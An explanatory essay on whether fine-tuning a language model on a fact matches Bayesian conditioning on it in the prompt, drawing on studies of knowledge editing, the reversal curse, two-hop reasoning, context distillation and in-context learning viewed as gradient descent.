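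The beliefs that result from fine-tuning on a fact and from conditioning on it in the prompt can also differ for a good reason. Suppose a model has trained on the records of millions of different coins. If its prompt contains 7 heads in 10 flips of one coin, it should forecast another head with probability 2/3. If it instead trains on that record, its forecast for the first flip of a new coin should stay almost exactly at 1/2, because one more coin among millions makes little difference. Similarly, a model prompted with the start of a novel in which London is in France should predict that the novel will continue that way, without changing its credences about geography.

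The test is therefore most informative for facts that, if true, hold in every document, such as where someone went to school. If the fine-tuned model and the model given the fact in its prompt disagree about the consequences of such a fact, fine-tuning has not conditionalized the prior that the model uses in context. But either model could have the better answer, and both could be wrong even if they agree.

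### Testing a model against its own prior

Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, ran this test on models they trained from scratch in an artificial language. Each sentence says that one of 200 objects comes before or after another. For each of 60 collections of texts, they simulated 15 authors who agreed about the order of some objects but not the rest. To measure a model's credence, they hid the word for "before" or "after" in a sentence and recorded the probability the model assigned to each word.

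They then trained the models on a sentence that contradicted something all the authors had agreed on. Suppose the agreed order is a, b, c, d, e, f. Learning that d comes before c only requires swapping two neighbours, but learning that f comes before c conflicts with more of the model's beliefs. For example, the model can no longer hold both that c comes before d and that d comes before f.

Models that trained on the new sentence alone came to believe it, but their credences became badly incoherent. Adding a fixed set of their earlier beliefs to the training data didn't help. Their credences became uninformative, and violations of transitivity (the rule that if a comes before b and b before c, then a comes before c) more than quadrupled. The results were much better when a model kept generating texts from its current beliefs and trained on them along with the new sentence. Its credences stayed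 about as coherent as before and moved towards the ones it had given earlier when the new sentence was in its prompt.

The agreement was only rough, however. Suppose a model's credence in A is 0.2 without E in the prompt and 0.8 with it. After training on E, a conditionalizer would have a credence of 0.8 in both cases. A model with a credence of 0.5 in both cases would have absorbed E, in that reading it again made no difference, but its credence in A would be too low. Betz and Richardson found a partial version of this error, in that the models' conditional credences also shifted during training. They describe the models as, at most, "noisy Bayesian agents".

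Appending E to texts generated without it worked about as well as generating texts with E in context, so the benefit of generated texts may not depend on the model deriving the consequences of E in context and then training on them. It may instead come from repeatedly training on current beliefs, which gives the model a chance to repair conflicts between them one at a time.

### Editing a fact in a synthetic world

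Hase and colleagues built a richer dataset, for which they could calculate an exact Bayesian posterior. They took people, places and properties from the public database Wikidata and generated 204 million tokens of simple sentences about them. Some properties depend on others, as when where people studied affects their likely occupation. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on these sentences until it had memorized more than 90 percent of the 100,000 facts.

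The Bayesian reference estimates probabilities from counts of sentences. To forecast a person's occupation, it averages over the schools the person might have attended:

P(occupation) = Σ P(occupation given school) × P(school).

Suppose someone attended school A with probability 0.9 and school B with probability 0.1. If 80 percent of A's graduates and 10 percent of B's are engineers, the probability that this person is an engineer is 0.73. If new evidence raises the probability of school B to 0.95, the probability that they are an engineer should fall to about 0.14.

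Hase and colleagues edited each fact by fine-tuning the transformer on it with rank-1 LoRA, in which each correction to a weight matrix is the product of one column and one row. One edit changed where Grace Stone Coates had studied, which should have changed her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The table gives the results for all edits that, like this one, should have changed a second, "downstream" answer. The error is the average distance between the transformer's probability and the Bayesian one.

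| Fact tested | Accuracy before and after the edit | Error before and after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 90%, 100% | 0.20, 0.04 |
| The downstream fact about the same person or thing | 97%, 1% | 0.34, 0.59 |
| The same property of someone or something else | 91%, 90% | 0.21, 0.20 |

The edit changed which answer was correct, so a transformer that kept all its old answers would score at most 3 percent. The fall from 97 to 1 percent therefore doesn't mean that the edit erased knowledge. The transformer learned the new school and otherwise answered almost as it had before.

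Some of this failure may come from the transformer's prior. In this world, a person's occupation depends only on the school, so the reference gives no extra weight to sentences that state the occupation directly. A transformer trained on many sentences calling someone a producer could reasonably keep that belief after a correction about the school, unless it has learned this unusual rule. The tested transformer's error on downstream facts was already 0.34 before the edits, so its credences were never very close to the reference. Hase and colleagues did not compare the edited transformer with the original one given the new fact in a prompt, which would have distinguished a bad prior from a bad update. They acknowledge that a larger model might do better.

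Tests on larger models generally lack an exact posterior, but they show a similar gap. *New News* (2025) gave models invented but plausible news about topics such as mathematics, coding and scientific discoveries, then asked questions that depended on understanding it. Models did substantially better with the news in the prompt than after ordinary fine-tuning on it. In *Fine-Tuning vs. RAG for Multi-Hop Question Answering with Novel Knowledge* (2026), training on unlabelled text barely improved models' answers to questions that required combining several facts.

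### Facts that work in only one direction

One simple failure is the reversal curse, which Lukas Berglund and colleagues described in 2023. A model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" often can't work out that B is A. For example, it may learn to complete "Daphne Barrington is" with "the director of *A Journey Through Time*" but fail to name Barrington when asked who directed the film.

Bayes' theorem relates the probability of the description given a name to the probability of the name given the description. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely names, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of being followed by this description, and training raises that chance to 1 for Barrington while leaving the others unchanged. The probability of Barrington given the description should then rise from 0.001 to about 0.5, or to 1 given that only one person directed the film. Gradient descent changes the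 weights that predict the description from the name, but nothing makes it adjust the reverse prediction to match.

*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues, 2025) compared fine-tuning and in-context learning on the same material, using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. The model was given Berglund and colleagues' invented celebrities and had to match each description to one of four names. It was almost always right when the whole dataset was in the prompt, but almost always wrong after fine-tuning, although guessing would be right 25 percent of the time. The training data also included other celebrities whose names came after their descriptions, and the fine-tuned model always preferred those names, whatever the description.

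This failure is severe, but it is partly due to the dataset. In another test, Lampinen and colleagues took a real hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects and replaced the words with nonsense. The model might learn that "gruds" are "abmes" and that "abmes" are "rony", and then have to infer that "gruds" are "rony". The model still did better with the documents in context than after fine-tuning on them, but the gap was smaller. With fine-tuning alone, it now scored above chance on reversed facts, perhaps because other sentences in the training data supported the same conclusions. The model had difficulty with both methods when the only training fact about a category was its parent category.

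In-context learning has limits too. On some questions, including syllogisms, a smaller version of Gemini did worse with the documents in its prompt than after fine-tuning on them. Replacing the celebrities' names with nonsense also made the larger model do much worse in context. By the chain rule, a frozen model always conditions its own distribution on the prompt, but that distribution may link a fact only weakly to its consequences.

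These tests also only partly check the equation at the start of this section, because Lampinen and colleagues looked only at which answer had the highest probability. A credence of 0.51 and a credence of 0.99 would both count as correct. Their results show that fine-tuning often leads to different conclusions from reading, but not how far apart the credences are when the conclusions agree.

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) found no such advantage for in-context learning when models learned artificial languages from examples. Fine-tuning was better at recognizing new strings similar to the training examples, and the two methods did equally well on less similar ones. But learning a grammar from many examples may take a different kind of inference than drawing consequences from a single fact.

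### Training on the consequences

If a model fine-tuned on a fact doesn't learn its consequences, developers can add them to the training data. Lampinen and colleagues had a language model generate these additions by rephrasing and reversing individual sentences, and by reading the whole dataset and writing out what followed from each document in light of the others. Models fine-tuned on the expanded data were nearly perfect on the reversed celebrities test, and on the nonsense hierarchy they often did better than models given the original documents in context.

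All of the added sentences came from the original data and the model's existing knowledge. An ideal Bayesian would learn nothing from them, because its credences would already reflect every consequence of what it had learned. The large improvement therefore shows that ordinary training had left much of the inference undone. In effect, the model does the inference in context, and training then stores the results in the weights.

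Context distillation trains a model to give, without a prompt, the outputs it gives with one. *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026) credits the method to Snell and colleagues (2022). If the training loss is the KL divergence from the prompted forecasts, training directly optimizes the measure used to test for conditionalization. But this guarantees success only on the questions used in training, and most facts affect more questions than anyone could list.

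How the developer arranges the data also matters. *New News* found that training on self-generated questions and answers helped models learn the news, but that including the news in the prompt during this training made learning worse. Lampinen and colleagues suspect a similar effect in their own data, because splitting expanded documents into separate sentences improved the results. The log loss may explain why, since its gradient for the score of the correct token is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If the news in the prompt raises p from 0.1 to 0.99, that gradient becomes 90 times smaller. The model can predict the answer from the prompt, so it can reach a low loss without storing the answer in its weights.

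### Why a stored fact can be hard to use

Part of the problem, according to recent work, is where and how fine-tuning stores a fact. Someone who learns that Anna's doctor is Ben, and that Ben was born in Oslo, can infer that Anna's doctor was born in Oslo. Balesni, Korbak and Evans reported in 2024 that language models often can't combine two such facts after learning them separately in fine-tuning, a failure they called the two-hop curse.

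*Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning often stores new facts in a network's earliest or latest layers, while multi-step reasoning relies on the middle ones. The model can then recall a fact when asked directly but can't use it in an intermediate step. When the researchers moved the internal representations of new facts to where the network needed them, the model recovered much of this ability.

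*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) gives a related explanation. Ordinary fine-tuning stores "Ben" as an answer to produce, but the next step of the inference requires a representation of Ben that the model can use to look up other facts about him. When the researchers stored facts in a form that allowed this lookup, models combined them more often than they combined facts they had already learned.

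How a model retrieves a new fact also depends on its earlier training. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) varied that earlier training while keeping the training on new facts the same, and found an effect on retrieval even when the earlier training involved unrelated or false facts. A trained network can have a credence that it is unable to use, which conditionalization doesn't allow for, so a single test question may give a misleading picture of what the network has learned.

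### When reading works like a training step

Some theoretical work suggests that the two kinds of learning are more alike than these experiments imply. Johannes von Oswald and colleagues showed in 2023 that a simplified transformer can carry out a step of gradient descent while processing its prompt, without changing its weights.

Suppose a learner predicts y as w·x, and its prompt contains pairs (xᵢ, yᵢ). After one gradient step of size η on the squared error, its prediction for a new input x is

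w·x + η Σ (yᵢ − w·xᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

The sum has the same form as the output of linear attention, a simplified version of the operation transformers use to combine information from different tokens. Linear attention multiplies each earlier token's "value" by the match between that token's "key" and the current token's "query", and adds the products. If the value is the error on an example, the key is xᵢ, and the query is x, the result is exactly the gradient step. With w = 0, η = 0.1 and the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), both calculations give a prediction of 3 at x = 3.

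This doesn't make the prediction Bayesian. If the noise and the prior both have a variance of 1, the posterior mean of w is 10/6, and the Bayesian prediction is 5. A step size of 1/6 would give this prediction exactly. With several weights, usually no single step size works, for the reasons given in the section on SGD. So a transformer could imitate gradient descent perfectly and still depart from Bayesian inference in the same ways.

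Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, prove a more general result, which doesn't require linear attention. Let a(x) be the output of an attention layer for the current token x without the context, a(C, x) its output with the context C, and W the weight matrix that receives this output. Removing the context and adding

ΔW = W [a(C, x) − a(x)] a(x)ᵀ / |a(x)|²

to W gives exactly the same result. This is a rank-1 change, like the edits that Hase and colleagues made, and it is the smallest change that has this effect.

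In general, no single change to the weights can reproduce a context's effect on every question, because the required change depends on the token. Suppose a layer doubles its input, and the context raises that input from 3 to 4, so the output rises from 6 to 8. Without the context, the input stays at 3, and the layer would have to multiply it by 8/3 to output 8. But if the context raises the input for another token from 5 to 6, the multiplier for that token would have to be 12/5.

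Dherin and colleagues also write the effect of each successive context token as a step of gradient descent. They point out that this is partly a matter of algebra, because any sequence of weight changes can be written this way for some choice of loss. Their experiments are better evidence that the steps resemble ordinary learning. In a transformer trained on linear regression, they compared the weight changes implied by the examples in a prompt with those from SGD on the same examples. The two had similar directions and reduced the error at a similar rate. In a one-layer transformer, they also fitted a single weight change to the effect of a context on up to 100 inputs, and it closely approximated the context's effect on new inputs.

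These results show that the weights can hold something close to what a model infers in context, at least in a small regression problem, but not that ordinary fine-tuning on a sentence finds the right change to the weights. Each regression example directly demonstrates the relationship the model has to learn, while a sentence about Daphne Barrington demonstrates only one use of the fact. SGD improves the model's performance on that use.

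### Comparing the two in bits

Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, measure both kinds of learning on one scale. The value of some data is the number of bits by which it reduces the log loss on a new query. If it raises the probability of the correct answer from 1/8 to 1/2, for example, it is worth 2 bits. They prove that, on average, for both context and fine-tuning,

value = information stored about the query + prior repair − decoding loss.

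Prior repair is the gain from correcting the model's general expectations. Examples with random labels can provide some of this gain by showing the model which format to expect. Decoding loss is how much worse the model's forecasts are than the best forecasts it could make from what it has stored.

The best possible forecasts are again the posterior predictive, here for the process that actually generated the data. Context helps more than fine-tuning exactly when its forecasts have the smaller average KL divergence from that distribution. The comparison therefore tests how well each method approximates the correct posterior, which may differ from the posterior implied by the model's own prior.

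Chlon and Huang first tested a transformer with about 104,000 weights that had already been trained to solve regression problems in context. When all the examples fitted in its context window, the text it can read at once, giving it the examples in context worked better than fine-tuning by 2.7 to 7.0 bits per query, where each query was a block of 16 examples. Every fine-tuning schedule they tried made the transformer worse on the tasks they used to choose a schedule, so the best choice was to leave the weights unchanged.

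The result eventually reversed in favor of fine-tuning when there was more data than the window could hold. The value of fine-tuning rose from 0.9 bits with 32 examples to 10.7 bits with 1,024, out of a possible 11.5. Fine-tuning overtook a window of 8 examples once there were 128 in total, and a window of 16 once there were 256. A frozen model can condition only on the examples in its window, and here most of the information was in the examples that didn't fit.

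Unlike the small transformer, GPT-2 did better with fine-tuning even when all the text fit in its context window. Its loss on new passages of Shakespeare was 0.35 to 0.55 bits per token lower after fine-tuning on other passages than after reading them in context, so the probability it gave the actual next token was typically 27 to 46 percent higher. Chlon and Huang attribute the difference to GPT-2's prior. Its general expectations about text suited Shakespeare poorly, and fine-tuning corrected them better than a prompt did. The small transformer's pretraining had already given it the right prior for its task, so its predictions from context were close to ideal.

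### Is fine-tuning a response to evidence?

Fine-tuning may give a model different beliefs than conditioning would, but this does not obviously make the model irrational. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) argue in *Are Language Models Rational?* that norms for revising beliefs do not yet apply to language models, although some other norms of rationality do.

One argument starts from what makes something a belief. A belief is defective just because it is false, whereas there is nothing wrong with imagining something false. A model that has only been pretrained is meant to match its training text, which contains contradictions, so contradictory outputs need not be a fault. Further training that rewards truthful answers can make truth the standard for the model's internal states. Its credences should then obey the laws of probability, for the same accuracy-based reasons that people's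 should.

One measure of a model's credence in a claim is its probability of answering "yes", divided by its total probability of answering "yes" or "no". Fine-tuning can change this number without changing what the model writes about its confidence. Hase and colleagues point out that an edit might raise a model's probability for the name of Beyoncé's latest album from 80 to 95 percent while the model still writes that it is 80 percent sure.

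Conditionalization is a norm for responding to evidence, but Hofweber and colleagues find it unclear what could count as evidence for a system that doesn't perceive the world. They describe fine-tuning and editing as "simply an external modification of the model". Similarly, if surgery gave a patient a new belief, we would not accuse the patient of reasoning badly.

However, the patient's beliefs now contradict one another. Hofweber and colleagues accept this, and say that norms of coherence apply to a model however it reached its present state. But as with the lottery tickets in the opening section, coherence at each time is not enough for conditionalization. An edited model could adopt the new fact about Coates's school and have coherent credences about her occupation that are unrelated to its earlier views about the school's graduates.

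A better reply is to assess the training procedure instead of the model. Developers choose how to train a model before they know what the new data will be, so a training method is a plan for responding to evidence. The accuracy argument for conditionalization is about such plans, whoever carries them out. We can use conditionalization to measure how well a training method works, just as we can call a thermometer inaccurate without calling it irrational. *Are Language Models Rational?* has four authors, all of whom also worked on the synthetic-world study, which uses a Bayesian standard in this way.

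The distinction between changing a model from outside and the model responding to evidence is also less sharp than the surgical analogy suggests. Betz and Richardson's models generated most of the sentences they trained on, so the models' existing beliefs helped determine how they changed. Even in ordinary fine-tuning, what a model learns may depend on how reliable the data seem. Hase and colleagues doubt that next-token training on a fixed set of texts teaches a model how to revise its beliefs, but they cite a 2024 finding by Krasheninnikov and others that language models sometimes learned more during fine-tuning from data that was more useful for predicting later data.
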